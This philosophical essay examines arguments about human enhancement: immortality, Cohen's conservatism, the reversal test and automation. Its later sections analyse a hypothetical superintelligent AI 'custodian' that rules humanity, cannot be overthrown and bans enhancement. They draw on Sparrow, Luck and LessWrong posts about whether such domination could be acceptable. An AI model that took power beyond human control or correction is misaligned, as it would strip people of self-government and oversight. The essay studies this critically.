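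John Martin Fischer answers the first half of the dilemma in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). Some pleasures do run out. A man who climbs a mountain to prove he can has no reason to climb it again. But people return to music, good food, sex and prayer all their lives without wanting them less, provided they leave enough time in between. Anderson and Tollefsen also think that nobody can exhaust goods such as knowledge and friendship, so they consider the wish for unending life reasonable in itself.

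Anderson and Tollefsen nevertheless think that an endless life on earth would be a curse, because people would go on suffering, failing and being selfish forever. This doesn't follow, because people would also go on learning and loving each other forever, and if a typical year of someone's life contains more good than bad, more years like it won't make her life miserable. They would accept another five or ten healthy years in middle age, have doubts about several decades, and think that extra centuries would seem more and more like a curse.

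The other half of Williams's dilemma makes gradual change look more threatening than it is. A girl who cares only about horses at fifteen may care mostly about her garden and grandchildren at seventy. At fifteen, she might have thought that later life sounded unbearably dull. But it was still in her interest to live to seventy, because each stage of her life grew out of the one before. A life of 500 years could change in the same way, although the links between its distant parts would be much weaker.

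Even if Williams is right about an endless life, he gives no reason to refuse a longer one. He thought people could die too early as well as too late, and people get bored at different ages. Elina had an advantage over most of us because she could choose to die when she had had enough.

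## Keeping what we already value, and the charge of status quo bias

Kass and Williams try to show that a very long life would be worse than it sounds. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, which could give us a reason not to replace it, even with something of greater value. He was a socialist, and his conservatism covers only good things, so it gives nobody a reason to keep an unjust law.

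*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) explains Cohen's view with an example. Suppose Michelangelo had carved his *David* from a unique block of material and later realised that he could have made an even more beautiful *Eve* from it. He offers to break up *David* and carve *Eve*, and everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better. Someone who cares only about how much beauty the world contains should accept the offer. Cohen thinks this person treats *David* as a mere container for beauty, when we should also value the statue itself.

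Cohen calls this particular value. He distinguishes it from personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to somebody. A woman may keep her wedding dress for decades, for example, even though she could buy a prettier one. Friendship usually involves both kinds of value. If you could exchange an old friend for a funnier and kinder one who lived nearer, you would probably refuse, and your friend would be hurt to learn that you had thought about it.

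The bias isn't absolute. Pugh and colleagues imagine a family that could put down its old, arthritic dog and get a livelier puppy. On Cohen's view, they should keep her. If she were blind, deaf and in pain, they might be right to put her down, but they should still regret losing her. Cohen doesn't say how much better a replacement has to be. According to Harry Brighouse's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), Cohen asks readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others that conflict with it.

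We may not need a special principle to explain these cases. Pugh and colleagues change the example so that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* when he thinks of an even better statue, which he could make only by destroying *Eve*. This seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, which people have admired for centuries. If history makes the difference, we can count it as part of what makes a statue valuable. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases in this way. Another explanation, from Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), is that we become attached to things that are part of our lives, and severing an attachment hurts. Either way, we have some reason to keep *David*, but that reason depends on the statue's history or on people's feelings, so it doesn't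 extend to everything valuable that exists.

### From statues to people

Cohen himself applied his view to enhancement. He imagined a man who has been replacing defective bits of his flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and found the scene ghastly. He also said he wouldn't want genetic manipulation to remove all our bad features, such as envy. He suggested that they are part of a package that makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

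This argument avoids several problems that other bioconservative arguments face. Pugh and colleagues note that it doesn't depend on religion or disgust, or on the idea that some things are wrong because they are unnatural. A person who accepts it can also admit that human nature has serious faults, since people are often attached to flawed things. She can even agree that a longer life or a better memory would be a benefit.

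But enhancement rarely replaces anybody. If Michelangelo carves *Eve*, *David* is gone, whereas a woman who takes a pill to improve her memory still has the same childhood and the same husband. Altering a building is a closer comparison. On Cohen's view, we might have reason not to add to St Paul's Cathedral even if the addition would improve it. But people, unlike cathedrals, change all the time, and those who love them often want them to change, for example by learning a language.

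Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's conservatism gives no general objection to enhancement, though it may limit how we should go about it. It may also support enhancements that preserve something valuable. If a drug kept a healthy woman's memory as good at eighty as it was at forty, it would be an enhancement, because she would remember more than health at her age requires, but it would also preserve the mind her friends have known for decades.

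The view has more force against enhancements that would change what people care about. Agar's other worry about radical enhancement is that it would make us lose touch with what we now value, even if we gained something better. In *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, Davies (2016) doubts that our values would change as severely as Agar predicts, but he accepts that radical cognitive enhancement might endanger our relationships with the people we love. He doesn't think the same worry applies even to radical anti-ageing treatment, because that would leave our core motivations alone. This seems right, since a husband whose intelligence increased tenfold might find his wife's conversation dull, but he wouldn't have that problem if he merely stopped ageing.

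### Partiality to humanity

Cohen's second reason for keeping human beings as they are is that "they are us". A racist could say the same about his own race. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu's *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016) therefore asks when favouring our own is reasonable. Most people think you may save your mother from a burning building before a stranger, but may not choose whom to save by skin colour.

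Williams thought that favouring human beings needed no further justification. He pointed out that when we hear that human beings are trapped in a fire, we do all we can to rescue them without asking anything else about them. Pugh and colleagues reply that a racist could also claim that his preference needs no justification. They add that we would make less effort if we heard that everyone trapped was permanently unconscious. We seem to respond mainly to the victims being persons, and a being of another species could be a person too.

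They find a better basis in Thomas Hurka's account of partiality to one's nation. Hurka thinks reasonable partiality depends on a shared history and on the good that the group has produced together. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades, but because that history was evil, it gives him no reason to favour them. A man who favours his wife has no reason to favour an exact copy of her, because he has no history with the copy. Most citizens of a country never meet each other, but together they may have created something valuable, such as a national health service.

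Humanity can meet both conditions. Human beings share the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and together they have produced science, art and much misery. Pugh and colleagues also suggest that our lives would mean less if we weren't part of this common project. They think that if you could rescue either a human being or an equally admirable alien from a fire, you may choose the human. They also think we could choose to save humanity over an alien civilisation that was objectively more valuable, at least up to a point.

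This strengthens Cohen's argument by explaining why a preference for humanity need not be a prejudice. It could give us a reason not to replace humans with posthumans even if posthumans would be better from an impartial point of view. But that reason is weaker than reasons based on what persons need. For instance, Pugh and colleagues think that improving people's moral motives might help prevent someone from using biotechnology to cause a global disaster. If so, the lives at stake would outweigh our attachment to human nature as it is.

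It also doesn't count against many enhancements. Moderate ones are unlikely to break our connection with the rest of humanity. Some radical ones might preserve it too. Longer lives, for example, would give people more time for the human projects they already care about. Pugh and colleagues think even enormous changes could be acceptable if they came gradually, since a species can keep its shared history through slow change, as a person does between childhood and old age. They conclude that partiality gives us a reason to resist only sudden, radical transformation.

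Even that claim may be too strong. If a couple's daughter were radically enhanced, they would still have carried her, taught her to speak and told her about her grandparents. They would share a history with her, which the man in Hurka's example does not have with the copy of his wife. Partiality based on shared history gives them a reason to favour their posthuman daughter over a human stranger. It counts most clearly against posthumans who had no such upbringing, such as a population that somebody designed and raised apart from everyone else.

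### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006), who support enhancement, suspect that status quo bias explains why people want to keep human beings as they are. This bias is a mistaken preference for an option because it is the existing one.

They begin with experiments on ordinary choices. In one, researchers gave some students a decorated mug for filling in a questionnaire and gave others a large bar of Swiss chocolate. They then offered everyone the chance to swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. If a share *m* of the students preferred mugs, and the two groups were equally large, the share who had received the wrong gift should have been about

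½(1 − *m*) + ½*m* = ½.

Half of them should have wanted to swap, whichever gift was more popular, but only about a tenth did.

Bostrom and Ord admit that this may not have been a mistake, because the students could have grown fond of their gifts. They think fondness is less likely to explain the results of a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. Nobody had assigned these customers to their service at random, so the two groups may have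 had different needs to begin with. But Bostrom and Ord say that further experiments have ruled out many alternative explanations for results like these.

People seem to favour the status quo partly because they mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. In one experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers said that the first programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they said that 400 people would die under it, only 22 per cent did, though the outcome was the same. Someone thinking about enhancement could make a similar mistake, because if she sees the end of humility as a loss and a cure for dementia as a gain, she may give the cure too little weight.

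None of this proves that opponents of enhancement are biased, since the experiments were about mugs, money and medicine. So Bostrom and Ord propose a check they call the reversal test. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even safely and cheaply. We can then ask her whether it would be good to lower it. If she says that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level should be better than any nearby level. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

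The reasoning is easier to see as a graph. Let *G*(*x*) be how well things go overall when average intelligence is *x*, and let *x*₀ be the present average. The objector believes that for a small change *d*,

*G*(*x*₀ + *d*) < *G*(*x*₀) and *G*(*x*₀ − *d*) < *G*(*x*₀).

Both can be true only if *x*₀ is at or very near a peak. But most points on a hilly curve are on a slope, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if human intelligence had stopped exactly at a peak. The test is less decisive about radical enhancement, because a large step could easily cross a peak and end up lower on the other side. A person could therefore welcome ten extra IQ points and refuse a thousand without being inconsistent.

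The reversal test doesn't reveal status quo bias in everyone who opposes enhancement. Sandel thinks parents already have too much influence over their children, so he would welcome a reduction. The test is harder for the President's Council on Bioethics to answer. In *Beyond Therapy* it raised doubts about much longer lives, then asked whether, if those doubts were sound, lifespans had already grown too long. It said it wouldn't want to shorten them, but denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject.

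### Why the present level might be best

People can sometimes explain why the present level of a trait is best. Bostrom and Ord consider four such explanations for intelligence and reject them all.

Evolution might already have found the best level of a trait. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, because natural selection would have removed people whose hearts were much too large or small. But our surroundings have changed. A larger brain needs more energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and a baby with a larger head was more dangerous to deliver before Caesarean sections. Evolution also favours traits that help us leave descendants, possibly including a taste for cruelty, whether or not they make us happy.

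Even an improvement might not be worth the disruption of changing. The metric system is better than American units, but it may not be worth replacing every road sign in the United States. If everybody became cleverer, schools would have to rewrite their courses and people might need harder games. Bostrom and Ord answer that this disruption would happen once, while the benefits would last. They acknowledge that this reply doesn't work for every trait. If everyone grew four inches taller, we would have to alter clothes, cars and buildings and would gain nothing obvious in return.

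Enhancement might also be too risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that its unexpected effects could include benefits. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of ours with much smaller brains, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could hardly have foreseen poetry or medicine. Cleverer people might also be better at preventing disasters such as pandemics, so refusing enhancement carries a risk too.

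The last explanation is that we have no duty to create better-off people, only to benefit those who will exist anyway. But enhancement could benefit people who already exist, either directly or because cleverer children would look after them in old age. Hardly anyone would choose to lower her own intelligence, for example by eating lead paint. If becoming slightly less intelligent would be bad for her, she needs a reason to think that becoming slightly more intelligent would not be good. Bostrom and Ord are less sure that radical enhancement would benefit her, because it might turn her into someone else.

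### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord also have a more elaborate version, the double reversal test. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. If *I* is the present level of intelligence and *d* is the damage, the therapy keeps people at

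*I* − *d* + *d* = *I*.

Most people would say we should use it. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear. The therapy still works, so people will rise to

*I* + *d*,

unless somebody stops them. Should we pour more poison into the water to keep everyone at *I*? That would be absurd. But if it is good to let people rise to *I* + *d*, Bostrom and Ord argue, it would also have been good to raise them there with the therapy if there had never been any poison.

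"The status quo" could mean the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if we do nothing, and the case separates the two. It also deals with some of the earlier replies. Schools would have to rewrite their courses when the poison faded, for example, but that wouldn't be a good enough reason to keep poisoning people.

Yet the case is not quite fair, because poisoning a water supply would be wrong whatever its effect on average intelligence. Suppose instead that people had taken a daily pill to make up for the damage. When the poison faded, they could return to their old level by stopping the pills. It would no longer be absurd to stop, though many people would rather carry on. The later decision is also better informed than the first, since by then everybody has had the therapy for years and doctors know whether it is safe.

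Bostrom and Ord ask whether enhancement would have good results overall, and mostly set aside moral constraints that don't depend on consequences. Someone who thinks parents must not design a child without her consent, or that people must not remake what God has given them, can agree that the results would be good and still object. So their tests can't refute Habermas's argument, though they can help us check his predictions about how edited children would feel.

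### Whether Cohen's view is a bias

Steve Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they suppose. He is also unconvinced by the example of the debating Australopithecus. The tribe would have lived longer with our intelligence, but he sees no good reason to think they would have been happier, since people in simple pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in modern ones.

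Clarke also distinguishes the fear that enhancement would succeed and have bad effects from the fear that the attempt would go wrong. The second fear is a reason to oppose either increasing or decreasing a trait. A man can refuse operations to lengthen or shorten his legs because he doesn't want surgeons to break them, even if he doesn't believe his legs are the perfect length. Bostrom and Ord assume that the treatment is medically safe, which removes the fear of botched operations, but a society could still mishandle a safe treatment, and that worry is also a reason to object to changes in either direction.

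Cohen's view offers another answer. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an error of judgement, in which people think an option better because it already exists. Cohen makes no such error, because he admits that the replacement may be better. He would refuse to lower intelligence because that would lose value, and he could refuse to raise it because that would lose something we cherish. If *c* is how much that second loss matters, he would refuse whenever

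*G*(*x*₀ + *d*) − *G*(*x*₀) < *c*.

*G* leaves out the loss of what we cherish, which *c* measures separately. The present level need not be a peak on the original curve. So Cohen's view can meet the burden of proof, but only if the change would destroy something we cherish and the gain is too small to outweigh that loss.

We can test this by changing the water-supply case again. Suppose a harmless pill would keep everyone at the old level of intelligence when the poison fades. Anyone who cherished that level would have a reason to take the pill, but few people would probably want it. They may cherish their friends' minds, but without the pill their friends would still be themselves, with slightly better memories. Now suppose instead that people would stop grieving for the dead when the poison faded. Many would take a pill to prevent that, even if they believed that life without grief would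 be happier. Cohen's argument therefore seems to explain some opposition to changing our emotions. If someone uses it to oppose a modest gain in memory but wouldn't take the first pill, her objection must have another source, possibly status quo bias.

Cohen's reason would also apply to people who had long been used to enhancement, and give them a reason to keep it.

### Enhancing people to keep things as they are

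John Danaher argued in 2016 that leaving things as they are may not be possible. Even if nobody enhances human beings, machines will keep improving, and they may destroy much of what we value about life now. He accepts Cohen's bias towards existing value and concludes that we should prioritize developing biomedical enhancement, because it could help people keep up with them.

Danaher's first example is work. A surgeon has spent years learning to make very precise movements, and much of the meaning in her life comes from being good at it. Her hospital then buys robots that are more precise and never get tired. Patients may do better, but she loses her work. A basic income would replace her salary but not her skill or her place in the community. He suggests the hospital could instead have given her drugs to steady her hands and improve her concentration, so that patients did better and she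 kept her job.

Danaher makes a similar argument about government. The motor vehicle registry in Massachusetts used a program to search its driving-licence photographs for false identities. When the program found two suspiciously similar faces, it automatically sent a letter cancelling the driver's licence. Danaher fears that as such systems spread, people will have to obey decisions that nobody can explain to them. Officials with enhanced eyesight might do some of this work themselves, and citizens with better memories and reasoning might find it easier to understand and challenge the rest. He also worries that people will achieve less in their private lives if they leave too much to machines.

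A conservative might prefer to resist both the machines and the enhancements. Danaher agrees that this would be ideal if it were possible, but he thinks automation is too deeply embedded in business and government for people to stop it everywhere. They might still stop it in particular places, for example with a law requiring a human surgeon in every operating theatre. That would protect surgeons' work without changing their brains, but patients would get worse care if robots were better at surgery.

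A greater difficulty is that automation is advancing quickly and enhancement slowly. Danaher concedes this, but he thinks it only makes developing enhancement more urgent. That follows only if the enhancements could arrive in time. A drug that steadied the surgeon's hands might let her match this year's robot, but she would need a stronger drug to match the next. If the robots kept improving, she could keep her job only by moving ever further beyond the human range. A conservative would then have to choose between preserving her work and the kind of person who does it.

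## Whether a custodian's ban would preserve these goods

In Danaher's example, a surgeon has to enhance herself or lose her work to a robot. Under the custodian the machines have already won, and she isn't allowed to enhance herself either. A bioconservative might still see some good in this, because human bodies and genes would stay as they are. To conclude that the ban spares people a harm, he needs four premises:

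1. Enhancement would erode some good that people now have.
2. The ban prevents this.
3. Imposing the ban does not itself destroy the good.
4. What people keep is worth more than what the ban denies them.

The arguments for the first premise are stronger for some goods than for others. If that premise is true, the second holds as long as enhancement is the only threat to the good, but sometimes there are other threats. For instance, the ban wouldn't stop parents from drilling a four-year-old in tennis, and Sandel thinks such parents also fail to accept a child as she is. The third premise is the most doubtful, because much of what bioconservatives value is hard to reconcile with a ruler nobody can resist.

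### Domination by a kind ruler

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that computers might one day take control and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about this ask how to make such machines friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a friendly machine would take away our freedom.

He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks that a person is free only if nobody dominates her. On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, meaning without regard to the interests and opinions of the people affected. A married woman in 1850 whose husband legally controls her money isn't free, even if he gives her whatever she asks for, because he could refuse. *Digital Domination* (2025)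 points out that freedom in this sense requires more than going through life unimpeded.

Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, only its own wishes would keep it from interfering with us, and it would dominate us however kind those wishes were. Sparrow considers three ways out. First, the AI might interfere only when that was good for us, but it would still be a dictator. Second, it might ask us what we wanted and do it. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and if they aren't convinced they must be able to check it, ultimately by overthrowing it, which we couldn't do to the AI. Third, its makers might guarantee that it would never want to harm us. But it could still harm us if it wanted to, and Sparrow doubts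 that anyone could build a superintelligence incapable of wanting to.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people under an AI to fawn on it, as dogs and cats do on the owners who feed them. People might not fawn if the AI had treated everyone well for centuries and they had stopped worrying. But his main argument would still apply, because it is about what the AI has the power to do.

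Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, grants that a friendly AI would dominate us but doubts that this would be so bad. A good and all-powerful God would dominate us in the same way, yet many people hope that such a God exists. Luck also imagines a decadent and fearful humanity deciding to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it, and argues that an AI that could stop this would be better than one that couldn't. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free rather than as free as possible. An optimal ruler would leave us as much freedom as it could while still stepping in when that was right. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' arbitrary power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy they need.

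This shows that freedom from domination can be outweighed, but its loss still has to be counted. The comparison with parents is also limited because children grow up. Luck admits this and doesn't claim that adults are too immature to govern themselves. Even by Luck's standard, the ban looks too broad. Luck thinks it would be right to stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but wrong to stop one who scolds a child slightly too harshly. Similarly, an optimal ruler might forbid an edit that made people want to conquer their neighbours, but would hardly forbid an adult to take a pill that helped her remember names.

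*If you're not supposed to end up as a pet*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, defends Minsky's future on the grounds that "It's better to be a happy pet than to be dead." Sparrow might agree, since he allows that some circumstances could justify becoming an AI's pet, but he insists that we see this as a threat and not as something to look forward to. The post adds that many people today don't live by their own strength, and that their lives still have value. That is true, but a pensioner who depends on other people is not at their mercy, because she can vote, sue the government and complain to a newspaper.

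### What the ban adds to custody

A custodian that let everyone enhance themselves could still change its mind, so it would dominate people just as it does under the ban. Sparrow's argument is therefore a reason not to build a custodian, but it doesn't by itself count against the ban. Luck quotes Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider still controls it. If the rider then stops it turning left, the horse loses an option, but it was already under his control.

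*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence could run the world without coercing anybody, just as the laws of physics govern everything people do without coercing them. Pettit would reply that a superintelligence, unlike gravity, could change its mind. Still, the comparison helps show what a ban would add. People might go for years without noticing a custodian that forbade nothing, but if it banned enhancement, everyone who wanted a better memory would find it imposing its will on them.

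The ban could also make people's subjection harder to escape. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators can control a central bank because they understand enough to judge its performance and can change its mandate. When an institution like this dominates people, they can reform it or replace its officials. If the domination comes from a permanent gap in ability, such reforms cannot end it. Rost discusses an AI with a limited mandate, and the problem is worse with a custodian without such a mandate.

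Biological enhancement is one of the few things that might narrow that gap from the human side, though perhaps not by much, given the shortage of matter that *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts. But someone who could follow half of the custodian's reasons could question them better than someone who could follow none, even if she could not overrule the custodian. The ban itself causes a harm by taking that chance away.

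### What would survive

Some of the goods that bioconservatives want to protect depend only on what people are like, while others depend on who decided that people would be that way. To tell them apart, we can compare the ban with a world where enhancement is biologically impossible. People there would have the same genes as under the ban, but nobody would have forbidden enhancement.

The two lawyers who competed for a partnership would be spared their race in either world, whatever had stopped them from taking the drug. The third premise is therefore true in this case. The fourth is more doubtful, because the custodian also forbids the memory treatment, which would have benefited them both.

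The human range of traits would also be the same in both worlds. People would still grow old, and each generation would make way for the next. In Joseph Walker's interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama calls longer lives socially disastrous because societies often change only when a generation dies. He mentions Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco as leaders who lived well past the point when their political lives should have ended. The ban would preserve this turnover among humans, but the AI custodian ruling them might never die.

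Self-government wouldn't survive under a custodian. Aristotle called human beings political animals, and if making our own laws is part of living well as a human being, the custodian damages human nature even if it leaves our genes unchanged. Rost cites the view that governing ourselves has value even when a higher authority would do it better. Most of this loss comes from being ruled by a custodian, but the ban adds to it by taking away the choice of whether to alter our species, which Annas and colleagues call the most important decision we will ever make.

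Fukuyama also worries that societies will want to engineer people to be compliant. In the interview he says that labour camps and propaganda failed to do this because human nature resisted them. The ban would protect people from parents or officials who wanted to engineer obedience. But if he is right about human nature, it would also preserve people's tendency to resist a master while subjecting them to a custodian they couldn't remove.

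The ban would prevent a gap in status among human beings. Fukuyama (2002), in a talk on *Our Posthuman Future*, recalled Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature hasn't made some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them. He fears that genetic engineering could create such a division. Under the ban, however, every human would be subordinate to the custodian. Fukuyama also told Walker that if a human-like species never developed past the mental age of seven, there would be a strong case for denying it full rights, such as the vote. A superintelligence could make the same argument about us. We could reply, as Ruth did to Ines, that we can still judge what is good for us, but we would have no way to make the custodian listen.

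The larger gap, between people and the AI custodian, would exist without the ban too, and a bioconservative could reasonably say that equality among neighbours matters more in daily life. Being subject to a distant machine along with everyone else may hurt less than being inferior to an enhanced cousin. So the ban protects part of equality, if people would have treated each other worse without it.

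Dignity would mostly survive the ban, because a ruler can't remove a person's equal worth by ruling her, any more than a jailer can by locking her up. Excellence would mostly survive too. Climbing Everest without drugs would be just as hard whether the drugs were forbidden or didn't exist, and a climber would lose only the credit for turning them down.

Giftedness is harder to preserve by force. Parents under the ban would have to take the child who came, which Sandel thinks teaches humility. But a man whose doctor locks up his whisky becomes sober, not temperate. Similarly, a woman who longs to edit her embryo and gives up only because the custodian would stop her hasn't learned to accept a child as a gift. A woman who never wanted to edit hers may well be humble, but she would have been humble without the ban. The ban could help only those who would otherwise have picked up the habit of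 mastery because everyone around them had it. There could be many of them, since Sandel's best argument is about habits, not individual motives.

Even unenhanced people would be living in a world that somebody else had mastered. The custodian would deliberately leave every child's genes to chance, so no child would be unbidden in Kahane's absolute sense, and a boy with a poor memory could ask the custodian why it had refused him a better one. The ban would also affect solidarity. Sandel fears that parents will be blamed for failing to enhance their children, but nobody could blame this boy's parents, and people might be kinder to him as a result. However, the custodian already feeds everyone and treats their illnesses, so people would have fewer occasions to help one another.

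The ban has the most mixed effect on authorship. It would protect Lena's authorship of her life from her parents, because her genes would be grown rather than made and her parents couldn't fix a plan for her life in her body. The custodian has no such plan either, since it closes off some options without steering her towards the violin or carpentry. Yet its relationship with her is one-sided in the way Habermas objects to. It would bind her all her life, and she could neither talk it out of the ban nor leave. If she wanted to improve her own memory at forty, the ban would override her authorship by preventing a change that Habermas's argument against determination by others doesn't apply to.

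### A ban that people choose

Bioconservatives usually ask for laws and treaties, and the custodian's ban is a poor substitute for these. In his 2002 talk, Fukuyama proposed regulating biotechnology to steer it towards clearly therapeutic uses. He compared this to the rules on human experiments, which slow medical research but which hardly anyone wants to abolish. *Toward a More Communitarian Future*, a review of his book, finds him less persuasive on how a liberal democracy should govern these technologies than on why they are worrying. Still, a clumsy law could differ from the custodian's ban in the way that matters to Pettit.

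Suppose a parliament bans enhancement by 60 votes to 40. People who wanted a better memory can't have one, just as under the custodian. But they can demand reasons, go to court, campaign for repeal and perhaps win the next election. Pettit thinks a law is not arbitrary, and so doesn't dominate anyone, when citizens share control over lawmakers and can effectively contest what they do. Habermas, as Rost explains him, similarly holds that a legitimate law has to come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. The custodian's ban would fail Habermas's test even if it copied the parliament's law word for word, because no such discussion produced it.

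A law against enhancement can also express humility, but only that of its supporters, who could remake themselves and have decided together not to. A woman who voted against the law and obeys it to stay out of prison is no humbler than she would be under the custodian. But she has better means of redress under the law, and its supporters have to persuade her fellow citizens.

If every adult alive voted for the custodian's ban, the custodian would at first be carrying out their will. But it wouldn't let them repeal the ban if they changed their minds, and their grandchildren would never have had a vote. Annas and colleagues want a rule that people can revisit, because cloning might save humanity from extinction if some catastrophe left everyone sterile.

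### An illustrative sum

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on how much people gain and lose. In an invented example, a custodian rules 100 people, 40 of whom want enhancement, which is worth 6 to each of those 40. All 100 share a good, such as solidarity, that is worth 3 to each of them. Everyone loses this good if enhanced and unenhanced people live together. If the two groups live apart, only the enhanced lose it.

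| | The 40 who want enhancement | The other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban, shared good intact** | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| **Ban, half the good destroyed by imposing it** | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| **No ban, groups mix** | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| **Separate voluntary communities** | 240 | 180 | 420 |

If the good survives intact, the ban is better than no ban by 60. The ban costs each of the 40 a net 3 and gives each of the 60 a gain of 3, so the larger group outweighs the smaller. If only a share *s* of the good survives being imposed, the ban yields 300*s*. This is more than 240 only if

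*s* > 0.8.

The ban is therefore worse than no ban if imposing it destroys more than a fifth of the good. *s* would be 1 for the lawyers' race but could be much lower for giftedness.

Separate communities do best because the 40 get what they want and the other 60 keep what they have. But the communities might not stay separate. If there is a probability *p* that the groups end up mixing, the expected total is

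420(1 − *p*) + 240*p* = 420 − 180*p*.

This is more than 300 if *p* is below two-thirds, so on these numbers even a rather unreliable separation would be better than the most successful ban.

Many bioconservatives would reject this calculation. Fukuyama tells Walker that the main charge against utilitarianism is that it adds up pain and pleasure without taking human agency and dignity seriously as the basis of rights. Habermas thinks morality depends on our seeing ourselves as authors of our own lives, so he wouldn't give that a value of 3 and trade it for better memory. Others would deny that enhancement is worth 6 to a woman just because she wants it, since she may be wrong about what is good for her.

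These are serious objections to the sum, but the first two also make the custodian harder to defend. If agency and dignity are too important to trade for benefits, people shouldn't trade them for an unenhanced humanity either. A bioconservative who accepts the custodian's rule to keep our genes unchanged is weighing one good against another.

### Voluntary reserves

A custodian could offer separate communities far more easily than any government, because it could keep them apart. Two posts on LessWrong propose something similar. *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests reserving the Earth or the Solar System for human beings forever, whatever happens in the rest of the universe, which might go to posthumans or digital minds. Setting aside one star system would sacrifice very little if, as the post estimates, a septillion (1 followed by 24 zeros) might be available. It also argues that people would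 think more clearly about which kind of future is best if their own survival didn't depend on the answer.

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* describes a reserve in more detail. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI's rapid improvement of itself, and AGI is AI with general abilities like ours.) Everyone now alive could choose to move to a galaxy without AGI, apart from an AI that only enforced this rule. No AI could manipulate them while they were deciding. Those who moved would wake up on a planet as much like the Earth before AGI as possible, and nobody outside would step in afterwards, even if the new society turned fascist. The post also considers milder versions, such as a ban that expires after 100 or 1,000 years, or copying each person so that one copy leaves and the other stays. Its author puts the chance of such a good outcome below 1 per cent.

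Both posts are mainly about keeping a place for human beings in a universe full of AI, and neither calls for a ban on enhancement. The second even favors people in the reserve becoming much more intelligent, if they do so slowly and carefully. But a custodian could apply the same design to enhancement, allowing it on most of the planet and forbidding it in a large region where people who valued an unenhanced life could live together.

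Bioconservatives have reasons to doubt that this would work. Annas and colleagues fear slavery and slaughter, and they also think that only an international ban can succeed, because scientists and laboratories can move between countries. Under ordinary governments, these are good reasons to worry about a reserve with posthuman neighbours. They are much weaker under a custodian, because a custodian powerful enough to enforce a total ban could also stop any attack and shut down any illegal clinic, which makes a total ban less necessary.

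A commenter on the second post also argues that humanity would lose its unity if people scattered across separate galaxies according to how much AI they wanted in their lives. If the shared good is the unity of all humanity, nobody can keep it by moving to a reserve. The 60 would then get nothing from separation, and the total would fall from 420 to 240. So the case for a reserve depends on which good it is meant to protect. A community of a million people could easily preserve its own sports, and probably its solidarity, but it couldn't preserve a nature that all humans share.

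Children would be born in the reserve without having chosen it. If they couldn't leave, the reserve would be a smaller version of the ban. If they could, it might slowly empty. But Amish teenagers in the United States can leave a way of life that rejects much modern technology, and most of them choose baptism and stay. Children born outside the reserve would find it harder to switch, because someone whose parents enhanced her as an embryo might not be able to undo it.

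People in a reserve would have chosen to live without enhancement, a choice the ban denies, but a reserve wouldn't free them from domination either. *When fooming* acknowledges that the AI enforcing the rule would probably have to stay ahead of them forever.

A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* points out another danger in giving everyone a share of the universe to use as they like. If 0.1 per cent of people wanted something that 95 per cent strongly opposed, such as torturing copies of a politician they hated, they could do it in their own share. A custodian would therefore need some rules that applied everywhere. It could ban torture without banning memory pills, because taking a pill doesn't torture anyone.

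### Who the ban would harm

Even if the ban made the world worse, it might be hard to find people it had made worse off. The comparison is simple for people alive when the ban begins. Suppose Lena is forty and wants gene therapy. Her life will go better or worse because she can't have it. But Sofia, born 200 years later, would probably never have existed without the ban. This is the non-identity problem: if Sofia's life is worth living, she can't complain that the decision to impose the ban harmed her.

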